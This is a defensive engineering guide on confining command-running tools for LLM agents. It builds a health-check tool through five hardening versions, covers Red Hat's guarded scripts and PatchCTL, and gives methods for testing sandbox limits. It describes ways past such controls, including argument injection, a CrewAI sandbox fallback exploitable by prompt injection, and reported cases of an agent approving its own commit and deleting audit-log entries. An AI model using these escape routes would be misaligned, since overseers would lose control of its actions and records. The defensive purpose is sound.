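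Red Hat's *CVE-2026-16526 PCP* (2026) describes how an attacker could go further if an administrator had loaded the component directly into PCP's main process, which is not the default. That process held an open connection to a helper running as root, and the shell inherited the connection. The helper started any program requested over it without checking who sent the request, so the account's own file permissions made no difference.

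Scott (2026), in *linux_sockets pmda*, fixes the first flaw by correcting the check and replacing the shell with a direct argument list. Even if someone reverses the check again, a semicolon will no longer start a second command. But the corrected check permits hyphens and the code splits the filter at spaces, so the fix alone does not rule out argument injection.

### Version 1: `curl` on an allowlist

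The rest of the example is made up. A host runs three web services called `shop`, `search` and `accounts`, which listen on ports 8001, 8002 and 8003 of its loopback address, 127.0.0.1. Each answers a request for `/health` with HTTP status 200 if it is working. An agent may check whether these services are working and do nothing else with them.

The first version of the tool server runs as root, because another of its tools restarts services. It lets the model write a command, splits the command into an argument array and checks that the first item is on an allowlist:

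```python
import shlex, subprocess

ALLOWED = {"curl"}

def run_command(line):
    argv = shlex.split(line)
    if argv[0] not in ALLOWED:
        raise ValueError("command not allowed")
    return subprocess.run(argv, capture_output=True).stdout
```

There is no shell, and the allowlist contains one well-known program, which developers use for health checks every day.

But `curl` is a general program for transferring data. It can send requests to any address the host can reach, including a cloud metadata service. It can upload local files, save downloads under any file name and read further options from a file. It also supports protocols besides HTTP, including one that reads local files. If `curl` runs as root, an attacker can take over the host by saving a download over a file that the system later runs. The allowlist permits all of this, so the attacker doesn't need a bug in `curl` or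 in the server.

### Version 2: a service name and fixed arguments

In the second version, the model sends only a service name. Inserting that name into a URL would still be risky, because a specially written name could change the address. The server therefore uses the name only to look up a port, and the developer fixes everything else:

```python
import subprocess, threading

PORTS = {"shop": 8001, "search": 8002, "accounts": 8003}
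LIMIT = 16 * 1024

def command(service):
    if type(service) is not str or service not in PORTS:
        raise ValueError("unknown service")
    return ["/usr/bin/curl", "--disable", "--silent",
            "--proto", "=http", "--max-time", "5",
            "--output", "/dev/null", "--write-out", "%{http_code}",
            f"http://127.0.0.1:{PORTS[service]}/health"]

def check_service(service):
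    with subprocess.Popen(command(service), env={}, cwd="/",
                          stdin=subprocess.DEVNULL,
                          stdout=subprocess.PIPE,
                          stderr=subprocess.DEVNULL) as child:
        timer = threading.Timer(6, child.kill)
        timer.start()
        try:
            output = child.stdout.read(LIMIT + 1)
        finally:
            timer.cancel()
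            child.kill()
    return "healthy" if output == b"200" else "unhealthy"
```

`--disable` comes first because `curl` ignores its settings file only if `--disable` is the first option. `--proto` permits only HTTP, and `curl` doesn't follow redirects by default, so a compromised service can't send it elsewhere. `curl` times out after 5 seconds. The server's timer kills it after 6, in case `curl` is stuck or an attacker has taken it over.

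The server reads at most 16 KB plus one byte of output, then stops the program. A normal result is three characters, because `curl` discards the page and prints the status code. The model receives one of two fixed words, so someone who controls a service can make it look healthy or unhealthy but can't use the reply to send the model instructions.

This version makes an argument-handling bug much less likely, but such a bug could do as much damage as before. If a later change let text from the model reach `curl`'s options, `curl` would still run as root.

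### Version 3: a dedicated account for the check

The administrator creates an account called `probe` in the same way as `history`, and the developer adds three arguments to `Popen`:

```python
user="probe", group="probe", extra_groups=[]
```

Python changes the child's identity after `fork` and before `execve`, so `curl` never runs as root. The last argument removes the server's additional groups. Python also closes inherited files, so the child couldn't use an open connection like the one in PCP.

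Since `probe` has its own user ID, the firewall can limit it to the three ports. These rules extend the table created for `history`:

```
nft add rule inet tools out meta skuid probe ip daddr 127.0.0.1 tcp dport 8001-8003 accept
nft add rule inet tools out meta skuid probe reject
```

If a compromised service exploits a memory error in `curl`, the attacker then controls a process that owns no files and can't connect to the internet. The process has only the access that every local account has.

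The server itself must still run as root, because only a privileged process can switch to another account this way. An attacker who exploits a bug in its JSON parsing could therefore gain root access without going through `curl`.

### Version 4: a container that reaches three ports

A container hides the host's files, processes and sockets from `curl`. But the check from version 2 doesn't work inside one, because 127.0.0.1 there means the container itself. Nothing in the container listens on port 8001, so the connection fails, and the tool reports that all three services are unhealthy.

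The quick fix is `--network host`, which makes the container share the host's network. But this removes the container's network isolation, giving `curl` access to every other service on the host's loopback address and usually to the internet.

A Docker network doesn't solve the problem neatly either. Docker's *Networking overview* describes internal networks for containers that don't need outside access, and the check could share one with services that run in containers. But Docker's *Bridge network driver* explains that containers on the same bridge network can reach each other without restriction, so the check could use all of a service's ports. An internal network may also leave the host reachable through its gateway address, according to krichprollsch in *Impossible to access the gateway/host from a container using an internal network*. On Docker Desktop, a container can reach the host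 through a special host name, but that doesn't limit the container to three ports.

For services on the host's loopback address, it is simpler to give the container no network and one Unix socket per service. systemd includes a small program, `systemd-socket-proxyd`, that forwards connections from a socket to a fixed address. These two files set it up for `shop`:

```
# /etc/systemd/system/health-shop.socket
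[Socket]
ListenStream=/run/health/shop.sock
SocketUser=probe
SocketMode=0600

[Install]
WantedBy=sockets.target
```

```
# /etc/systemd/system/health-shop.service
[Service]
DynamicUser=yes
ExecStart=/usr/lib/systemd/systemd-socket-proxyd 127.0.0.1:8001
```

`DynamicUser` runs the forwarder under a temporary account. The other two services each need a similar pair of files with their own port. The server then starts the check with this command, in which 993 is the user and group ID of `probe`:

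```
docker run --rm --pull never --log-driver none \
  --network none --user 993:993 --read-only \
  --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 64m --memory-swap 64m --pids-limit 16 \
  --mount type=bind,src=/run/health,dst=/run/health,readonly \
  --entrypoint /usr/bin/timeout \
  registry.example.com/health-curl@sha256:DIGEST \
  --signal=KILL 6 /usr/bin/curl --disable --silent \
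  --proto =http --max-time 5 \
  --output /dev/null --write-out '%{http_code}' \
  --unix-socket /run/health/shop.sock http://localhost/health
```

Most settings come from the launch command for `run_tests`, but the limits are smaller, at 64 MiB of memory and 16 processes. The server should pass them as an array, as before, and allow a few more seconds for Docker to start the container. `localhost` in the last line only fills in the request's host field, because `curl` connects through the socket. The read-only mount stops `curl` from replacing the socket files but still lets it connect to them.

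A hijacked `curl` can now reach only three ports on the network, but it can still send them any request, not just `/health` requests. If `accounts` offers administrative functions to anyone who connects locally, the attacker can use them. The service should require a password for those functions or offer the health check on a separate port.

The tool server still has root's power, and moving it to an ordinary account wouldn't help as long as it controls Docker. The separate launcher described for `run_tests` would solve this, because the server could then run under its own account and send the launcher one of three service names.

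### Version 5: a timer and a status file

The last version separates the check from the tool call. A systemd timer starts a small program every minute, whether or not an agent has asked for anything:

```
# /etc/systemd/system/health-update.timer
[Timer]
OnCalendar=minutely
AccuracySec=1s

[Install]
WantedBy=timers.target
```

The program runs the container from version 4 once for each service and writes the results and the time to a file. It writes to a temporary file and then renames it, so nobody reads a partial file. The program needs root privileges to control Docker, but it takes no input from the model or the tool server. The only outside data it handles is the container's output. It reads at most 16 KB of that output and compares it with `200`.

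The tool only reads the file:

```python
import json, time

def check_service(service):
    with open("/run/health-status/status.json") as file:
        report = json.load(file)
    if type(service) is not str or service not in report["services"]:
        raise ValueError("unknown service")
    age = int(time.time() - report["checked_at"])
    if not 0 <= age <= 180:
        return "unknown: no recent check"
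    return f"{report['services'][service]}, checked {age} seconds ago"
```

The restart tool moves to its own server. The health server no longer has to start processes, switch users or use a network, so systemd can run it under the `health` account with `PrivateNetwork=yes`, which leaves it only a private loopback interface. The client connects through a Unix socket, as with `history`. The health server should be a system service with a `User=` line because, according to ArchWiki, systemd can't properly sandbox services in a user's own session.

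The drawback is that results can be out of date. Checks run every minute, so a result is normally up to a minute old, and somewhat older if several services are slow to answer. This hardly matters for a morning report, but an agent that has just restarted `shop` might read a result from before the restart and restart it again. The reply includes the result's age so that the agent can recognise this and wait for a newer result. The three-minute limit covers a worse case, in which the timer has stopped and the file would otherwise show a healthy service for days.

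If agents often need fresh results, the administrator can add a socket that starts the same program immediately. The socket should accept no input and allow perhaps one extra run every ten seconds. PatchCTL, a commercial service for updating Linux machines, similarly scans for packages every six hours but lets users start a scan from its dashboard.

The timer also starts 4,320 containers a day for three services, even if no agent ever calls the tool. But an agent stuck in a loop can't flood the services with checks. Version 5 is the better choice for routine monitoring, because a minute's delay matters little and the process that handles the model's requests has almost no rights.

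### What an attacker gains from each version

In the table, we assume that a bug in argument handling lets an attacker choose `curl`'s options, and that a bug in `curl` or the server lets the attacker run any code in the process that has the bug.

| Version | Bug in argument handling | Bug in `curl` | Bug in the tool server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `curl` on an allowlist | Root on the host; no bug needed | Root on the host | Root on the host |
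| 2. Fixed URL and arguments | Root on the host, but such a bug is much less likely | Root on the host | Root on the host |
| 3. Dedicated account for `curl` | Files open to every user, public local sockets, three ports | The same, plus the host's process list and any attack on the kernel | Root on the host |
| 4. Container | Any request to the three services | The same, plus attacks on the kernel through the container | Root on the host, through Docker |
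| 4, with a separate launcher | A check of the wrong service | As in version 4 | Rights of the server's account; can start checks |
| 5. Timer and status file | At most, a file that `health` can read | As in version 4; can also falsify the next report | Rights of `health`, without a network; can mislead the model |

The first entry for version 4 depends on the service name affecting only the end of the command, after the image name. Docker treats anything before the image name as one of its own options, so a bug that put the model's text there would give an attacker root.

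Versions 3 and 4 greatly reduce the damage from the first two kinds of bug but not from the third. The server reads whatever the model sends, so it is a likely target. A developer who has time for only one change to version 1 should move the whole server to a restricted account. `curl` would inherit that account, so the change would improve all three columns.

### Red Hat's fixed tools and guarded scripts

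Red Hat's linux-mcp-server lets an agent diagnose problems on Linux machines using either a fixed catalogue or free-form scripts. It is still a developer preview, which Red Hat doesn't support for production use.

By default, Red Hat's server offers only read-only tools with fixed functions, such as reporting disk usage or listing active services. When Red Hat introduced the server, it said that the agent had no open shell and that the server's commands were "pre-vetted". One tool reads log files, but only those an administrator has listed. RHEL Lightspeed, the Red Hat project behind the server, states that the tool can't read any file if the list is missing. This is the opposite of how mcp-shell originally behaved without a configuration file.

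The server normally runs on the same machine as the agent's client and connects to the target machine over SSH. Red Hat's *Using the MCP server for RHEL to enable AI assistants* tells the administrator to create a non-root user called `mcp` on the target, so an argument-handling bug would usually give an attacker that user's rights there. A bug in the server itself would also expose the user's account on the client machine, including the SSH key. Red Hat recommends running the server in a container, which protects most of the user's files, but the container still needs the key. As with 127.0.0.1 in version 4, "local" then refers to the container, so the server can't inspect the machine it runs on.

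Two details weaken this design. RHEL Lightspeed suggests adding the account to groups such as `systemd-journal` to make more logs readable, but members of that group can read the whole system journal. An attacker who controls the account could then read the journal directly, bypassing the tool's list of permitted files. The sample SSH settings in Red Hat's documentation also turn off verification of the target's identity, a practice RHEL Lightspeed advises against on untrusted networks.

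Red Hat added free-form scripts because the fixed tools were too limited for some problems. In its example, users can't create files on a disk that has 9.7 GB free. The fixed disk tool shows the free space but not the number of inodes, the records a file system needs for each file. The agent runs `df -i` as a script and finds that all 12,583,104 inodes are in use. One more fixed tool could have closed this gap. The agent then raises the share of the disk reserved for inodes from 30% to 35%, a step that is harder to foresee.

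RHEL Lightspeed's *Guarded Command Execution* describes what happens to a script before it runs:

1. The agent submits the script with a description and states whether it only reads data.
2. A second model, the gatekeeper, checks that the script matches the description, follows a fixed policy, is easy to understand and isn't malicious.
3. If the script changes the system, the user has to approve it. Other scripts run without a prompt.
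4. The server runs the script on the target, in a sandbox "if possible".

According to RHEL Lightspeed's *Script Execution*, the validation step returns a token. To run a read-only script, the agent sends back only this token, so it can't have one script checked and then run another. For scripts that need confirmation, the agent sends the script again, and the details must match those the gatekeeper checked.

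Most of these safeguards are checks made before a script runs. If an attacker can disguise a harmful script as read-only, the user never sees the script. RHEL Lightspeed lists three models it has tested as gatekeepers, but the column for their scores contains only question marks. It also calls the sandbox "currently rudimentary". The firmest limit is therefore the permissions of the account on the target machine, but the new feature gives administrators a reason to loosen them. Changing a file system's settings requires root, so an administrator who wants the agent to make such repairs has to give the account more power than `mcp` has by default.

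The fixed tools are safer for a production machine, while the scripts are more useful for a difficult fault on a machine the operator is willing to rebuild. An administrator can choose either set or both. RHEL Lightspeed notes that offering both may not improve results, because scripts can do everything the fixed tools can and the longer list of tools may confuse the agent. Adding the fixed tools to the scripts also doesn't improve security, since an attacker would use the scripts.

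### PatchCTL's list of operations

PatchCTL installs a background program, which it calls an agent, on each Linux machine it manages. The agent isn't a language model. It receives commands from the company's servers and, according to PatchCTL's *Agent Security*, accepts four: `check_updates`, `install_updates`, `get_package_info` and `health_check`. It runs as root because package managers need root privileges to install updates.

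The list of operations is good because it contains no general command, and PatchCTL states that the program validates every parameter. The program also opens no ports and makes only outgoing connections, so an attacker can't connect to it directly over the network. But the list is a check inside a root process, like the checks in version 2 of the constructed example. An attacker who exploits a bug in the code that reads commands or runs the health check can bypass the list.

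PatchCTL's documentation also mentions a "sandboxed execution environment" without describing it. The systemd file in PatchCTL's *Installation on Ubuntu & Debian* contains three hardening settings, and none of them confines a hostile root process well:

- `NoNewPrivileges=no` provides no protection.
- `ProtectHome=read-only` prevents changes to home directories but leaves private SSH keys readable.
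- `ProtectSystem=full` makes `/usr`, `/boot` and `/etc` read-only. The file doesn't remove any of root's capabilities, however, so an attacker could make these directories writable again.

The last setting also conflicts with the program's purpose. Package managers write to `/usr`, so a package manager that the service started in the usual way couldn't install most updates. Either the published file doesn't work or the program has a way around the restriction.

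Only part of PatchCTL's job needs root. On Ubuntu and Debian, any user can list the installed packages, and most health checks need no special rights. PatchCTL could handle those tasks and the network connection in an unprivileged process, and use a small root helper to refresh package lists and install approved updates. An attacker who took over the unprivileged process could then request an approved update but couldn't run arbitrary code as root.

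## Testing that the limits hold

A "healthy" result from the health check shows only that `curl` reached the service. The result would be the same if `curl` ran as root with access to every file and network on the host. To test the confinement, someone has to attempt what the profile forbids and confirm that each attempt fails in the expected way.

### Six forbidden attempts

The script below makes one harmless attempt per run. The tester puts it in place of `curl` in the launch command from version 4 and uses a copy of the image with Python and the script added. All other settings stay the same.

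```python
import socket, subprocess, sys, time

def read():
    open("/srv/marker.txt").read()

def write():
    open("/tmp/limit-test", "w").close()

def connect():
    socket.create_connection(("192.0.2.10", 9000), timeout=2)

def start():
    subprocess.run(["/usr/bin/systemctl", "--version"], check=True)

def memory():
    block = b"x" * (200 * 1024 * 1024)

def outlive():
    subprocess.Popen(["/usr/bin/sleep", "60"], start_new_session=True)
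    time.sleep(30)

ATTEMPTS = {f.__name__: f for f in
            (read, write, connect, start, memory, outlive)}
try:
    ATTEMPTS[sys.argv[1]]()
    print("SUCCEEDED")
except OSError as error:
    print("refused:", error)
```

The tester creates the marker file on the host, makes it readable by every user, and starts a listener on another machine. That machine's address replaces `192.0.2.10`.

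The program should first run on the host without any limits, and all six attempts should succeed. Without this check, a misspelled path could be mistaken for a working container, because both produce "No such file or directory". *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) used this kind of control for a coding agent's sandbox, and all 74 of its test attacks reached their goal with no defence in place.

In the container, the results should be:

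| Attempt | Expected result | What refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| `read` | "No such file or directory" | The container's own view of files |
| `write` | "Read-only file system" | `--read-only` |
| `connect` | "Network is unreachable" | `--network none` |
| `start` | "No such file or directory" | The image, which doesn't contain `systemctl` |
| `memory` | Killed almost at once, exit code 137 | The memory limit |
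| `outlive` | Killed after 6 seconds, exit code 137, nothing left running | `timeout`, then the process namespace |

The test writes to `/tmp` because any user can normally write there. Ordinary file permissions would block a write to `/etc` even if someone had deleted `--read-only`. The last two attempts end with the same exit code, so the tester has to time them to tell them apart.

The launch command doesn't stop a process from starting other programs in the image, such as `curl`. Those programs inherit the container's limits, which is worth confirming by repeating the tests from a child process. A smaller image gives an attacker fewer programs to use.

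`outlive` starts another process in a separate session, so a server that kills only the program it launched will leave that process running. Version 3 of the health check fails this test. Its server kills the test program after 6 seconds, but `sleep` keeps running and holds the output pipe open, so the server waits for `sleep` to finish. In the container, the kernel kills every remaining process when `timeout` exits. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar fault in coding agents, where a task's ID referred to a wrapper and the actual process could keep running after the task was reported stopped. The tester should therefore check the host's process list instead of trusting the tool's report.

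### Testing one layer at a time

A layer is useful only if it still works after the one in front of it fails, so each test should simulate that failure. The test program already does this for the server's argument check, because it replaces `curl` entirely.

To simulate a container failure, the tester runs the program directly on the host as the `probe` account. The firewall should block the program's connection with "Connection refused", and trying to read a marker file that only the developer can read should fail with "Permission denied". The other attempts will succeed, because `probe` can read public files, write to `/tmp` and run ordinary programs, and nothing limits its memory or time. The container's memory limit therefore has no backup. That may be acceptable, since losing it risks an outage rather than stolen data, but the profile should record the gap.

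To simulate a failure of the account restriction, the tester runs the container with `--user 0`, which makes the program root inside the container. The results should still match the table.

Testing layers separately also shows which ones depend on others. In *Names Are Not Objects*, the approval system worked, but only the sandbox protected its records. With the sandbox removed, the agent's process could approve its own commit by editing the stored approvals, and it could delete entries from the audit log.

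The tester should record which layer refused each attempt. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) notes that a refusal labelled "sandbox" can come from a check made before the command ran. The tester should also test the layers together, because they can interfere with each other. *ParseGap* (2026) found that a rule approving certain commands in Codex could switch off a sandbox that had worked when tested alone.

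Counting failed attacks isn't enough either. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) ran 94 commands that its sandbox should have stopped and sorted them by outcome:

- The tool or shell layer refused 57, and the approval layer refused 4.
- The agent itself declined to run 5.
- 10 could not run in that installation, and 11 ran without any effect.
- 2 were inconclusive.
- 5 ran and had an effect.

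Only the 61 refusals by the tool, shell or approval layer show that a limit worked. Five commands had an effect. Three deleted files inside the workspace, one gave an unreliable result because the agent had created files of its own, and one deleted a decoy file outside the workspace, on another drive. That last command returned exit code 0 and no denial message, so the tester could detect the escape only by checking whether the file still existed.

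### SandboxEval and later test suites

Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025), in *SandboxEval*, built a more systematic suite for platforms that run code written by language models. It contains 51 handwritten Python tests:

| Area | Tests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed information | 19 | Environment variables, processes, file ownership |
| Changes to files | 17 | Moving, overwriting or changing the owner of a file |
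| External communication | 8 | DNS lookups, SSH, email, cloud storage |
| Dangerous operations | 7 | Filling the disk, becoming root, shutting down |

A suite like this could wreck a badly configured machine, so many tests use a harmless substitute. For example, tests check whether the user has permission to write to a file rather than overwriting it, and write a few random bytes to a directory rather than filling the disk.

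The researchers ran the suite on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code as an ordinary user under gVisor, with resource limits and almost no network access. Dyff blocked every test of external communication and every dangerous operation. On a research laptop without these protections, all the communication tests and the forced shutdown succeeded. The suite also found environment variables in Dyff's container that held keys, internal addresses and hashes, so the developers reviewed whether the container needed them.

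A test counts as "denied" if it doesn't return the expected outcome, so a broken test can look like a working limit. The laptop run rules this out for the tests that succeeded there. Tests that query permissions instead of attempting the action can also be wrong, because the two don't always match. Landlock, for instance, doesn't affect such queries, so a test could show that a file is writable when Landlock would refuse the write. For a single tool, it is better to make the real attempt on a marker file.

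*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) groups SandboxEval with five other benchmarks on escapes and attacks, but some of those measure what a model will do rather than whether an environment is secure. SandboxEscapeBench, for example, tests whether models can break out of deliberately weakened containers. According to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), each container sits inside a virtual machine so that a successful escape does no harm, which is a sensible precaution for anyone testing with real exploits.

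Boundary-Bench, the test framework from *Permission Denied*, runs three kinds of test before an agent starts. Direct tests attempt each forbidden operation. Adversarial tests try to get around the limits, for example through a nested shell, a numeric address or an unusual port. Enablement tests confirm that permitted operations still work, which catches a sandbox that blocks everything. Boundary-Bench leaves files readable, so its limits protect against tampering but not disclosure.

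In *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, Gore (2026) tested controls through the agents, running 23 tests on agents with and without protection. Some tests used canary tokens, which are unique strings that reveal a leak if they turn up elsewhere. Gore reports that the models' randomness made the security outcomes inconsistent. If a model declines to attempt a forbidden action, the test doesn't exercise the sandbox, so most tests should run the program directly.

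The agent should run at least one test itself, to confirm that its commands run inside the sandbox. Anthropic tells Claude Code users to ask Claude to run the test commands, because commands that users type themselves usually run outside the sandbox.

### Refusing to start without a limit

Tests before deployment can't detect a limit that disappears later. The firewall rules for `probe`, for example, vanish at the next reboot if nobody has saved them. A service can repeat the tests whenever it starts and refuse to run if one fails, which engineers call failing closed.

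OpenParallax, a personal agent described in *Parallax* (2026), tests its sandbox before the first call to a model. The agent's process tries to write a file on the host, read a known host file, connect to an unauthorised address and access the more privileged process that runs its tools. OpenParallax logs the results, and it doesn't start if any attempt succeeds.

The start-up check in OSAPI only confirms that the program has the rights it needs, so an account with far too many rights would also pass.

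For the health check, the administrator can add one line to the service file of the program that launches the containers:

```
ExecStartPre=/opt/health/test-limits
```

systemd starts the service only if this script succeeds. The script should run a normal health check as well as the six attempts, and compare each result with the table. If it checked only that the attempts failed, it would pass whenever Docker was down.

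Some software instead runs the command without its usual protection. CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, had a tool that ran Python code in a Docker container. According to CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026), the tool switched to a weaker sandbox if Docker was unavailable. That sandbox blocked some Python modules but not `ctypes`, which can call C functions directly, so an attacker could use prompt injection to run code outside the sandbox.

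CrewAI's tool checked for Docker before every run, but if the check failed, it ran the code without Docker's isolation. CrewAI said it had documented this fallback, but acknowledged that users might expect Docker's isolation throughout. It later removed the tool and now directs users to external sandboxes.

By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to true makes it exit instead. An organisation that relies on the sandbox should turn this setting on and also disable the option to retry failed commands outside the sandbox.

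Software can also reject a dangerous configuration. OpenClaw refuses to create a container that uses the host's network or has no seccomp filter, according to Miggo's *CVE-2026-27002*. But checking the configuration doesn't reveal bugs in the sandbox itself. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) describes such a bug in the open-source package behind Claude Code's sandbox. Before version 0.0.16, the package did not properly enforce the network limit if the policy listed no permitted domains. A reviewer would have read the empty list as blocking all network access, but the `connect` attempt would have exposed the bug immediately.

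### Logs, updates and unused permissions

If an administrator finds a strange process on the host, the logs should show which tool call started it. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) points out that the operating system doesn't make this link automatically, so the software has to pass an identifier into each process and log. For the health check, the server can create an ID for each call, and the launcher can include it in the container's name and write an entry such as:

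```
{"call": "c-4821", "session": "s-93", "operation": "check_service",
 "service": "shop", "profile_version": 12,
 "container": "health-c-4821", "exit_code": 0, "duration_ms": 640}
```

The profile version shows which rules applied at the time. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes a similar record but stores hashes of the arguments to protect private data. Hashing would add little privacy here, because anyone could hash the three service names and compare the results with the stored hashes.

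The tool must not be able to change its own log. Li and colleagues list agents writing their own audit logs as a problem that operating systems have no ready defence against. The launcher should write the entries, under an account that the tool server can't use. A hijacked server could still send a false call ID, but it couldn't erase the record of the container.

A process can also affect an unrelated process by writing a file that the other later acts on. *Agent-Warden* (2026) tracks these cases, which a log of parent and child processes would miss. Version 5 of the health check passes results this way, so its status file should include the ID of the run that produced each result.

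Updates need a deadline and someone responsible for installing them. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) treats containers and virtual machines as trustworthy only on the assumption that developers fix the flaws that capable agents find in them. Those fixes have no effect until someone installs them. For the health check, this means updating the kernel, Docker and the pinned image, then running the tests again. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends testing the outer protections against the agents they are meant to contain, so a new model is another reason to repeat the tests.

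Permissions tend to grow over time, for example when someone grants access to a directory to fix an urgent problem and never revokes it. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) warns that a directory mounted for debugging could expose its hidden test answers again. Settings can also combine unexpectedly. Claude Code merges lists of permitted paths from several settings files, so a strict list in one file doesn't cancel a broad list in another. A reviewer should therefore examine the combined settings.

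The administrator should check the logs for operations that nobody has used for several months and remove them completely. If the company shuts down `search`, the administrator should delete both its name from the tool and the forwarder for port 8002. Otherwise, the forwarder would connect the container to whatever program used that port next.

### Acceptance checklist

A reviewer can approve a tool if all of these statements are true. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) gives people who write agent benchmarks similar rules on root, control sockets, network access and reviewing permissions for each task.

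- Each operation has a current permission profile, and someone still uses it.
- The model can't choose a program, add an option or name a path outside a fixed list.
- The process doesn't run as root and can't reach Docker's socket or any other socket that controls the host.
- All six attempts succeed without limits and fail in the expected way with them, while the permitted operation still works.
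- Each layer has passed its tests with the layer in front of it removed, and the profile lists any gaps.
- The service refuses to start if a test fails, and it never falls back to running commands unconfined.
- The reviewer can pick any logged process and find its tool call, and the tool can't edit the log.
- A named person installs updates to the kernel, container software and images by a set deadline, then repeats the tests.
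- Someone reviews any file the tool can write before a trusted program runs it, including the Makefiles that Zed warns about.
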